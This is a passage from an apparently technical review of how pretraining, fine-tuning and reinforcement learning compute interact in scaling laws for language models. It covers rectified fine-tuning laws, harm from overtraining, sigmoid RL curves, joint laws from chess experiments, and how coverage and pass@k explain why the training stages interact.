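D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and D_l is the "pre-learned data size", which represents what the model already knows about the task from pretraining. The experiments covered 30 models of 100 million to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on between 200 and about 1.6 million examples. With the smallest datasets, the loss fell slowly at first and then more steeply. The rectified law can reproduce this shape, unlike an ordinary power law with a floor, because the first examples add little to a large D_l. Its average error was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for an earlier formula with the same number of constants.

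Suppose β is 0.5 and better pretraining doubles D_l from 100 to 200. With 100 fine-tuning examples, D^β is 10, and the reducible loss falls from B/110 to B/210, a cut of 48%. With a million examples, D^β is 1,000, and the same improvement cuts the reducible loss by only 8%. The formula adds the knowledge from pretraining to the knowledge from fine-tuning, so having more of one makes the other matter less. Lin and colleagues fitted D_l separately for each model and dataset, so their law doesn't specify how fast D_l grows with pretraining compute. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) later adopted the rectified law for training on machine-generated text.

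### Does better pretraining make fine-tuning data more useful?

Using ten times as much fine-tuning data removes some share of the reducible loss, and the laws differ in how that share depends on pretraining. Under the multiplicative law, the share is the same for every pretrained model. Under the additive law, it rises with more pretraining, because the fine-tuning term makes up more of the remaining loss. Under the rectified law, it falls if pretraining raises D_l and leaves the other constants unchanged.

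*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that, in two-stage pretraining, increasing the second-stage data by a given factor removes a smaller share of the reducible loss when the model has had more first-stage training. Its formula is multiplicative but adds an interaction term, which makes the exponent for second-stage tokens shrink in proportion to the logarithm of the number of first-stage tokens. Suppose the exponent is 0.10 and ten times as much first-stage training lowers it to 0.08. Ten times the second-stage data then removes 17% of the reducible loss instead of 21%. The model with more first-stage training starts the second stage with a lower loss but gains less from it. An ordinary multiplicative law fitted to lightly trained models would therefore overestimate the benefit of the second stage for heavily trained ones.

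Pretraining can also run out of things to contribute to a particular task. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a formula in which p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

The term G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, does not shrink with more pretraining. He fitted the formula to 750 fine-tuning runs on five datasets, starting from 15 checkpoints of one model with 2.8 billion parameters. For an encyclopedia of fictional people, G was 2.57, and the pretraining term had shrunk to about 0.05 by the last checkpoint, so unlimited further pretraining would remove only about 2% of the reducible loss. For recent mathematics papers, the figure is about 20%, but the data are also compatible with a gap of zero, which would remove this limit.

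Under Barnett's formula, fine-tuning data always removes the same share of the reducible loss, as in the multiplicative law, but the benefit of pretraining has a ceiling. His results do not test multiplication against addition, because all five formulas he compared multiply the pretraining and fine-tuning terms. The fine-tuning datasets were also tiny, with at most 1,100 tokens.

### When more pretraining makes the tuned model worse

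Barnett's formula and the multiplicative and additive laws all predict that more pretraining improves the fine-tuned model, if only slightly. Hernandez and colleagues had already found exceptions. With large amounts of Python data, their smallest models did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained on text first. They called this ossification, because the pretrained parameters seemed unable to adapt fully to the new data. But they had not tuned their training settings for fine-tuning, and thought better settings might remove the problem.

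Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a similar reversal in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned checkpoints from its pretraining run to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on one common dataset, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks. This put it level with the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Because additional pretraining improved the original model but made the tuned one worse, this is a crossover interaction, which no change in the scale used to measure performance can remove.

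To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the models' parameters. The same amount of noise damaged models more if they had been pretrained longer. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but eventually the growing fragility outweighs the improvement. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

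Choosing the best learning rate for each model only partly solved the problem. In tests of a 30-million-parameter model on six fine-tuning tasks, very long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the task being trained for two of them, and on general text for four. Much of the harm is therefore forgetting, which a law fitted only to loss on the fine-tuning task would not include.

It is unclear how widely the result applies. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and left open whether it would appear with more. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, but the larger model was trained on only about 430. The models that Zhang and colleagues used to vary pretraining data were trained on at most about 280, and Barnett's on about 110. If the ratio of tokens to parameters determines when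 the harm begins, the larger OLMo model and those used by Zhang and Barnett were not trained on enough tokens to show it. Springer and colleagues also left reinforcement learning to future work.

The harm may come partly from the learning rate and not only from the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the OLMo-1B checkpoints differed in both. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their small models by lowering the rate to zero in every run, and the harm still appeared. But Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that lowering the rate contributes to the harm. They found that it makes the loss rise more sharply when the model's parameters change slightly, which worsens forgetting during fine-tuning.

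Changes to the pretraining recipe may therefore prevent some of the harm. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends not lowering the learning rate at all, and extended its tests to billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla amount. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) instead changed weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Across nine pretrained models and six reasoning datasets, stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning at every learning rate tested. The model that performed best before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards, even though all nine were the same size and were pretrained on the same amount of data.

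## Fitted laws for pretraining and reinforcement learning

Researchers usually measure the effect of RL by the share of problems a model solves. This share cannot exceed 100%, so a power law that fits loss may not fit it. For language models, researchers first looked for the curve that a single model follows as its RL compute grows, then studied how pretraining changes that curve.

### The curve for one model

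Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a curve that could predict long RL runs from short ones. In most of their runs, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Every 100 training steps, they measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

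R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as RL compute grows without limit. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the steepness of the curve.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, a steepness of 1 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56.4% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000. The first tenfold increase adds about 16 points and the second only about 3.

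Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The run followed the prediction closely, and the fitted ceiling was 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same data had a ceiling of 100%. When they left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, but the sigmoid's did not change. They repeated a shorter run three times and found that the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

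Some training choices raised the ceiling, while others mainly helped the model approach it with less compute. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Two newer loss functions, the formulas that turn rewards into parameter updates, also raised it by a large margin. Larger batches and a longer limit on reasoning raised it too, although both slowed progress at first. Letting the model write new rollouts while training continued on earlier ones left the ceiling almost unchanged, but the model reached it sooner because the chips spent less time idle.

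These effects depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, then reversed them one at a time. Most reversals, including the changes to precision and loss function, now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling and mainly affected its efficiency. A ceiling therefore depends on both the model and the training method, and a better method may raise it.

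The experiments provide little evidence about how pretraining affects the curve. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token. It had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and exceeded that model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. But the two models differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues leave a joint law for pretraining and RL to future work.

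The formula does show what such a law would need to settle. It can be rearranged as

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

The left-hand side divides the gain made so far by the gain still to come. Suppose that better pretraining cuts the midpoint to a tenth and changes nothing else. The model then needs a tenth of the RL compute to reach any given score, so better pretraining multiplies effective RL compute by ten. If pretraining raises the ceiling instead, the better model eventually reaches scores that the weaker one cannot match with any amount of RL, and effective compute has no finite value at those scores.

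### Do larger models learn faster?

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the same RL method to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models on more than 50,000 maths problems and measured the share of 500 other problems that each model got wrong. Their law is

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

L is the error rate, N is the number of parameters, and X is either the RL compute or the amount of RL data. E(N) sets the overall level of error for each model size. The slope k(N) determines how fast the error rate falls as X increases. Multiplying X by ten multiplies the error rate by 10^−k.

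If k were the same for every model, this would be a purely multiplicative law for the error rate. RL would remove the same share of errors from a small model as from a large one. Tan and colleagues found instead that k rises with model size and then levels off:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max is the upper limit of k, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half that limit. For models without instruction tuning, a fit to sizes up to 32 billion parameters gave a K_max of 0.152 and an N₀ of 17.4 billion. With these values, ten times the RL compute removes about 10% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model and 25% of those of a 72-billion-parameter model. Doubling the larger model to 144 billion parameters would raise its reduction to only 27%. Model size and RL compute therefore reinforce each other when measured by error rates, but the effect weakens as models grow.

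The result looks different on other scales. A model that solves 6% of problems could double its successes while removing only 6% of its errors. The table applies the fitted slopes to each model's final score to show what the last tenfold increase in RL compute would have done on three scales.

| Parameters | Final score | Fall in error rate | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
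| 0.5 billion | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 billion | 11.6% | 2.7% | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 9.6% | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| 32 billion | 54.0% | 20.3% | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| 72 billion | 60.7% | 24.6% | 1.27 | 1.68 |

For models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, RL multiplies the success rate by almost the same factor at every size. The interaction between model size and RL is clear in error rates, weaker in odds, and nearly absent in success rates. The calculation is rough because it assumes that each model followed its fitted line to the end of training, but it shows that whether larger models learn faster from RL depends heavily on how one measures learning.

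The law can predict how fast a model of a new size will improve, but not its score, because Tan and colleagues have no formula for E(N). They predicted the slope of the 72-billion-parameter model well from the smaller models. The levelling-off is uncertain, because only one Qwen model was larger than 32 billion parameters. Estimates of N₀ range from 11.5 to 28.3 billion, depending on the type of Qwen model and the method of fitting. Four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters fitted the same formula, but with a K_max of only 0.07 to 0.09.

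Whether RL has a ceiling is also unclear from these runs. The main law has none, because its error rate keeps falling towards zero. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped alternative that has one:

L(N, D) = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D₀(N))^β)

D is the amount of RL data, and the first two terms form a floor that no amount of RL can lower. The first, L_∞, is the same for every model, and the second shrinks as models grow. N₀ here is a different constant from the N₀ in the formula for k. The last term is the part that RL can remove, and its size, λ, depends on the model. Fits to the first 30% of each run put λ at 7 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 33 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 31 for the largest. Both formulas fit the data well, but only the other one allows RL to make up for a small model indefinitely.

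All these results concern maths. The same training barely improved the models' scores on code and science questions, and it made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles. The law's only pretraining variable is also model size, so it cannot predict the effect of pretraining the same model on more data.

### A joint law from chess

Shen and colleagues varied both model size and pretraining data in their chess experiments to separate their effects. They pretrained models on records of human games, with compute varying by a factor of a thousand. They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 puzzles with worked reasoning, in which the model writes out several possible continuations of the game before choosing one. Finally, they trained the models with RL on further puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining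 and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

Most of the runs were too short to come near a ceiling, so Shen and colleagues could not fit the whole sigmoid. Instead, they replaced it with a straight line. If we plot the score against the logarithm of RL compute, any short stretch of the sigmoid is close to its tangent:

R(C) = R_ref + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, which they set at 10²⁰ operations, and R_ref is the score at that amount. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Differentiating the sigmoid gives the slope at any point on the curve:

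g = B × ln 10 × (R − R₀) × (A − R) / (A − R₀)

The slope is zero at the starting score and at the ceiling, and greatest halfway between them. With a steepness of 1 and a total gain of 40 points, it peaks at 23 points per tenfold increase in compute. A model with a larger measured slope may therefore have a higher ceiling, have a steeper curve, or be closer to its midpoint, and the straight line alone is not enough to determine which.

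It is often impossible to tell from short runs whether the line or the sigmoid is right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both to RL runs on language models and finds that each explains, on average, more than 99% of the variation in the data used for fitting. Predictions for maths were reliable up to twice the compute in the fitted range, but predictions for coding and planning were more variable.

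Shen and colleagues then looked for properties of the pretrained model that could predict R_ref and g. The score at the reference compute depended on pretraining loss, L_pt, which they measured on human games that the model had not seen. The slope depended on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T. This gives the joint law:

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

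The function f rises exponentially as pretraining loss falls. The slope g rises linearly with log N and log T. Shen and colleagues fitted both functions to results on medium-difficulty puzzles, which none of the models had come close to mastering.

RL preserved the advantage of better pretraining: models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after RL. The strength of the rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. But this does not show that the gains multiply, because the correlation would be just as high if RL added 10 points to every model's score.

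The slope is evidence of an interaction, because RL compute added more percentage points to the score when the model had been pretrained on more data. With ten times as many pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 1.7 points more. For example, if ten times the RL compute adds 5 points for one model, it would add about 6.7 points for the same model pretrained on ten times as many tokens. Over the full range of RL compute in the experiment, a factor of 10,000, the difference would be nearly 7 points. Ten times as many parameters, with the number of tokens unchanged, raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute by a further 0.4 to 1.4 points, depending on which runs were included in the fit.

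### Testing the joint law

Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time, refitting f and g to the other 35, and predicting the missing run. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points. When they used the run's measured pretraining loss instead of predicting it from N and T, the error fell to 1.0 point, so about half of the original error came from the pretraining formula.

A harder test left out every run of one model size. The error was 1.3 points for the 20-million-parameter models, 1.6 for 50 million and 1.7 for 200 million, but 4.8 for 680 million. Only the last case required predicting results for a model larger than any used to fit the law, as forecasting does. Shen and colleagues take 4.8 points as the best available estimate of the error for still larger models. By comparison, the interaction adds only 1.7 points when pretraining tokens and RL compute both grow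 tenfold.

The law predicts a run's general level better than the shape of its curve. For the typical run left out of the fit, a flat line at the run's average score fits the data better than the law's prediction. Shen and colleagues point out that some runs hardly changed during RL, so even a small error in level would make the law look bad by this measure. When the law used the measured pretraining loss, it fit the typical run better than the flat line.

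The slopes are noisy. When the law was fitted without one model size, its typical error in predicting that size's slopes was 0.6 to 1.1 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, not far below the 1.7 points that ten times the pretraining data adds. The correlation between predicted and measured slopes was 0.79. The fine-tuning stage may also have biased the comparison between model sizes. Shen and colleagues meant to adjust how the models track position in long texts, but the adjustment was not applied. Applying it improved the fine-tuned models, especially the smaller ones.

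The interaction also depends on puzzle difficulty. The larger and better-pretrained models soon solved nearly all of the easiest puzzles, so more RL could add little and their slopes were low. Gains that always multiply the odds of solving a puzzle would produce a similar pattern.

A straight line must also stop fitting at some point, since no score can exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues describe the line as a local approximation and warn against reading it as evidence of unlimited gains.

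They could estimate the ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter models, because larger ones would have needed about ten times as much RL compute. Across ten of these small models, the fitted ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings, and a linear fit on that loss accounted for 90% of the variation. If this holds for larger models, RL cannot fully make up for weak pretraining, because a model with a ceiling of 12% would never reach 40%, however long the RL run. However, the ceilings are extrapolations and apply to only one RL method.

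### Does the interaction survive on other scales?

More pretraining data increases both the slope, in percentage points, and the score. On a logarithmic scale of success rates, the interaction stays positive only if the slope grows by a larger proportion than the score. If better pretraining raises a model's score from 10% to 20% and its slope from 3 to 4.7 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, a tenfold increase raises the weaker model's score by 30% of its starting value and the stronger model's by only 23.5%. The interaction is then positive in percentage points but negative on the logarithmic scale.

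Shen and colleagues do not report the constant needed to calculate g, so we cannot make this comparison exactly. They do report fitted curves for the score before RL and after 10²⁰ operations of RL, both as functions of pretraining loss. The table compares the two curves at four values of the loss.

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after RL | Gain in points | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
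|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.55 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 10.4% | 24.2% | 14 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.46 | 15.4% | 38.3% | 23 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

As pretraining improves, the gain from RL rises from 5 to 23 points, but RL multiplies the success rate by between 2.3 and 2.5 throughout. Most of the interaction therefore disappears when the gain is measured as a multiple of the success rate. RL multiplies the odds of success by about the same factor for the two weakest models, but by a clearly larger factor for the better-pretrained ones. The Qwen models showed the same pattern, as RL multiplied their success rates by roughly equal factors and their odds by rising ones.

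This is some indirect evidence that the gains from pretraining and RL multiply in the most literal sense, at least while models still fail most of the problems. The table uses fitted curves instead of individual measurements, and the curve for scores before RL explains only 70% of the variation. The table also covers the whole gain from RL, whereas the slope describes the gain from one amount of RL compute to another. RL cannot keep multiplying the success rate by 2.3 once models solve nearly half of the puzzles before RL.

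### How to divide the compute

Shen and colleagues also used the joint law to estimate the best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. They combined it with the Chinchilla formula, refitted to chess, which predicts pretraining loss from N and T. They considered 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters and total budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations. For each size and budget, they calculated the score for about 400 ways of dividing the compute. As the budget grew, the best model size increased, and the best share for RL rose from about 20% with a 50-million-parameter model to 28% with a 680-million-parameter model.

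The direction of this trend is more certain than the percentages. Many ways of dividing the compute give almost the same predicted score, so a developer could choose a share noticeably different from the best one and lose less than half a point. But the whole range of near-best shares moved upwards as the budget grew. The measured runs show the same trend, with RL's share rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. That increase is larger partly because the model's size was fixed. A small model gains less and less from additional pretraining data, while a developer who can also choose a larger model keeps benefiting from pretraining for longer.

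Some of the predicted rise may come from the formulas themselves. Pretraining loss has a floor, so f levels off as pretraining continues. In the chess fit, the floor is 0.412, which limits the score at the reference RL compute to about 68% even with unlimited pretraining. The straight line for RL has no such limit, so the law tends to favour RL as a model approaches the pretraining floor, whether or not real RL runs would keep improving.

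A rise in RL's share is evidence against a multiplicative law with fixed exponents, which would keep the share constant. But it does not show that pretraining and RL reinforce each other. In the chess fit, the best budget for a 680-million-parameter model includes roughly sixty times as much pretraining compute as the best budget for a 50-million-parameter model. Over that range, an additive law with an exponent of 0.16 for pretraining and 0.05 for RL would also raise RL's share from 20% to about 28%, without any interaction in the loss. The share could be rising only because returns to pretraining diminish faster than returns to RL.

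### From chess to maths

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about a billion parameters. They pretrained it mostly on maths text and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. To make early and late checkpoints comparable, they trained each one on another 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint on worked solutions and trained it with RL for up to 3,000 steps on about 25,000 maths problems.

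The main patterns from chess appeared again. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the relationship became tighter as RL compute grew. The slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. The chess results are therefore less likely to depend on some peculiarity of chess, such as its small 81-token vocabulary.

The maths experiment is a narrower test than the chess one. It used one model size, so it cannot show how size and RL compute interact. All the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, so a quirk of that run would affect them all. The model was trained on 200 billion tokens, or about 200 per parameter, far fewer than the roughly 2,500 per parameter at which Springer and colleagues saw harm in a model of similar size. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether very long pretraining would eventually harm RL too. Shen and colleagues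 present it as a qualitative case study and do not claim that the constants from chess apply to language models.

*EvoLM* (Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained with different amounts of pretraining, continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL. According to Shen and colleagues, it showed that gains after post-training can level off as pretraining and RL compute increase. They explain that each further increase in pretraining compute lowers the loss by less, and the score after RL depends on that loss, so the benefit after RL shrinks too. On this account, the combined gains can level off even if extra pretraining doesn't leave RL with less to improve.

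### Reinforcement learning without pretraining

RL also has scaling laws without pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They measured model size by the number of operations needed per game frame. The best model size grew roughly as the 0.44 power of the compute budget in Starpilot and the 0.43 power in Craftax, so with ten times the compute, the best model was about 2.7 times as large.

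This result does not show that model size and the amount of RL reinforce each other, because the best size also grows with the budget under the Chinchilla formula, which only adds the effects of size and data. To detect an interaction, Zheng and colleagues would have needed a joint formula for size and training, but they fitted separate laws for the best size and the best performance at each budget.

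Their results do support measuring performance in odds. Zheng and colleagues ran every agent on the same set of game levels and counted how often each agent outscored each of the others. They used these counts to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which equal differences in rating mean equal odds of winning. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the best agent's rating by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which correspond to odds of about 4 to 1 and 3.6 to 1 of beating the agent with a tenth of the compute. Laws fitted to the agents' average game scores made much worse predictions for larger budgets. Even the Elo laws predicted ratings about 80 points too high in both games for the largest runs, which used a hundred times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit.

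In the Craftax runs, model size and compute also interact in a way that no change of scale can remove. The larger of two models did better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agents were replacing one skill with another. Early on, the agents earned most of their reward by fighting enemies. They then learned to enter a dungeon, which gave more reward, and largely stopped fighting. They therefore did not need a larger network to hold both skills, and the smaller model could train on more frames with the same compute. Despite this reversal, a smooth law fitted across the whole range of budgets predicted the best model size at 10¹⁸ operations to within 3%.

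## Why the stages interact: the chance of sampling a correct answer

A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pretraining largely determines how often it succeeds. RL can reward only the correct answers the model produces, and extra attempts at inference help only if one of them is correct. All three stages therefore depend on coverage, the probability the model gives to correct answers before further training or selection.

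### From pretraining loss to coverage

A small improvement in prediction can raise coverage a lot, because most solutions have many steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right with 80% probability solves the whole problem in 1.2% of attempts. At 85% per step, it succeeds in 3.9%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage relative to a source of good answers, such as an expert. If the expert gives answer y to problem x with probability π(y|x), and the model gives it with probability π̂(y|x), the coverage profile is

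Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N].

Cov_N is the chance that the model is at least N times less likely than the expert to give the answer that the expert gave, so lower values are better. If every problem has one correct answer and the expert always gives it, Cov_100 is the share of problems that the model solves in at most 1% of its attempts.

Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work when the grader is perfect. With a number of attempts proportional to N, the model falls short of the expert by an amount proportional to Cov_N. They don't prove this for RL, and write only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary for methods like GRPO.

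The paper's main theorem explains why pretraining produces coverage. For a simple class of models with d dimensions, trained on n examples, Cov_N is at most about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. More training data therefore improves coverage, and the length of the answers hardly matters.

Pretraining loss gives a much more pessimistic estimate because it adds up over the tokens in an answer. For a 1,000-token answer, a reducible loss of 0.001 per token gives a total of 1. Chen and colleagues use this total to show that about e^(total/ε) attempts are enough to come within ε of the expert's success rate. With a total of 1 and an ε of 10 percentage points, that is about 22,000 attempts, and halving the loss cuts it to about 150. But this rule often greatly overestimates the attempts needed, because a few answers that the model almost never gives can dominate the average loss while affecting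 only a few problems. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph puzzle, the total loss grew with answer length but the coverage profile did not. Coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the loss improved.

The theorem makes three strong assumptions: some model in the class matches the distribution of the training data exactly, training finds the model that fits the data best, and the data include correct answers to the task with some minimum probability. Chen and colleagues show that coverage can still depend on answer length when the model is trained with ordinary gradient descent. The theorem also has no term for compute, so it can't supply the exponents of a joint scaling law.

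Loss can still predict coverage well when the models share a domain and a training recipe. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, pretraining loss explained 77% of the variation in pass@1 after supervised fine-tuning and 89% of the variation in pass@16.

### More attempts at the same problem

If attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Better pretraining raises p, and more inference compute raises k. The table shows the effect of doubling p, k or both, starting from 100 attempts.

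| Starting p | Neither doubled | Either doubled | Both doubled | Four times the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 18% | 33% | 38% |
| 2% | 87% | 98% | 99.97% | impossible |

When success is rare, the gains almost multiply. In the middle row, adding the separate gains in percentage points would give 27% and multiplying the success rates would give 35%, so the actual 33% is much closer to the multiplied result. In the last row, either improvement alone leaves so few failures that the other can add almost nothing.

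On another scale, the gains multiply at every level. If S is the chance of success, then

−ln(1 − S) = k × [−ln(1 − p)].

For small p, the term in square brackets is almost equal to p, so doubling the coverage has about the same effect as doubling the number of attempts, whether the success rate is 1% or 99%.

This formula applies to one problem, or to many equally hard ones. Real tests mix easy and hard problems, so researchers fit separate laws to repeated sampling. Doubling k doubles inference compute, but the pretraining compute needed to double p depends on the model and the task.

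### Why better pretraining speeds up reinforcement learning

A model trained with GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. For a group of N attempts, the chance of a useful mixture is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, a formula that Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, use to explain why RL fails on hard problems. For groups of 16, it gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Useful groups | Attempts per useful group |
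|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,008 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 16 |
| 90% | 81% | 20 |
| 99% | 15% | 108 |

Raising p from 0.1% to 1% cuts the RL compute needed for each useful group by a factor of about nine, so better pretraining and more RL compute almost multiply here too. From 1% to 10%, the factor is 5.5, and above 50%, raising p further makes useful groups rarer. This may be one reason RL curves are S-shaped, with the model learning slowly while it almost always fails, faster once it sometimes succeeds, and slowly again once it rarely fails.

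Larger groups don't solve the problem of rare success. At a 0.1% success rate, doubling the group size nearly doubles the chance of a useful group but also doubles the compute required. Most useful groups would contain only one correct attempt, which makes the update noisy. Chen, Gao and Wu estimate that a problem with this success rate may need 10,000 or more attempts per group for a stable update.

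They instead raised p before starting RL. They fine-tuned a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters on several worked solutions to each problem, then applied RL only to problems the fine-tuned model solved at least 5% of the time. On 200 new problems in combinatorics and probability, the original model scored 2.6%. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 4.3% and RL alone to 3.5%, but the full method reached 14.2%, well above the 5.8% that multiplying the separate gains would give. This comparison does not isolate the effect of combining the two stages, because the full method also repeated both stages several times and used larger groups when RL failed. On general reasoning puzzles, the full method scored 6.8%, lower than the 8.6% from RL alone.

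### How reinforcement learning can cancel the gains from sampling

RL can also lower coverage on some problems while raising it on others. Suppose that on each attempt, a model has a 0.2 probability of solving any problem in one half of a test and a 0.02 probability of solving any problem in the other half. Suppose RL then raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero.

| | Before RL | After RL |
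|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

RL quadruples the success rate for a single attempt, but with nine or more attempts the original model does better. This is a crossover interaction, because RL helps when inference compute is low and hurts when it is high. All of the harm comes from the harder half of the problems. If the success probability on those had stayed at 0.02, pass@1 would have risen to 46% and pass@100 would still be 93%.

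The success rate on the harder problems can fall because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Training rewards the methods that work on the easier half, which can make other methods less likely. The harder half does little to counteract this, since at a success rate of 0.02 all 16 attempts fail in 72% of groups.

### Original models that overtake their RL versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this reversal in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual reasoning, mostly using publicly released RL models. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the maths benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters had a solve rate about 9 percentage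 points higher than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

The changes on individual problems also resembled the worked case. After RL, a 7-billion-parameter model had both more Minerva problems that it solved on nearly every attempt and more that it never solved. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The reversal also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Making the RL model's outputs more random, to match the variety of the original model's, did not remove the gap.

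From these results, Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods make a model find its existing solutions more often but don't give it new ones. Their evidence that RL adds no new solutions is weaker than their evidence for the reversal. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a 0.1% success rate on it, so these tests cannot distinguish a very low success rate from zero. They directly checked whether the RL model's solutions were already likely under the original model, but only on two problems. They also leave open whether a model trained with much longer RL could overtake the original model at large k.

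By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the success rate at every number of attempts tested, so it can add coverage that the student model lacked.

### Correct moves from the tail

What RL changes is easier to examine in chess because each position has a limited number of legal moves. Shen and colleagues found that RL raised pass@1 throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in their larger models and sometimes fell slightly. To explain the difference, they sampled 128 reasoning traces per puzzle and estimated the probability of each legal move before and after RL.

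On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely. On hard puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

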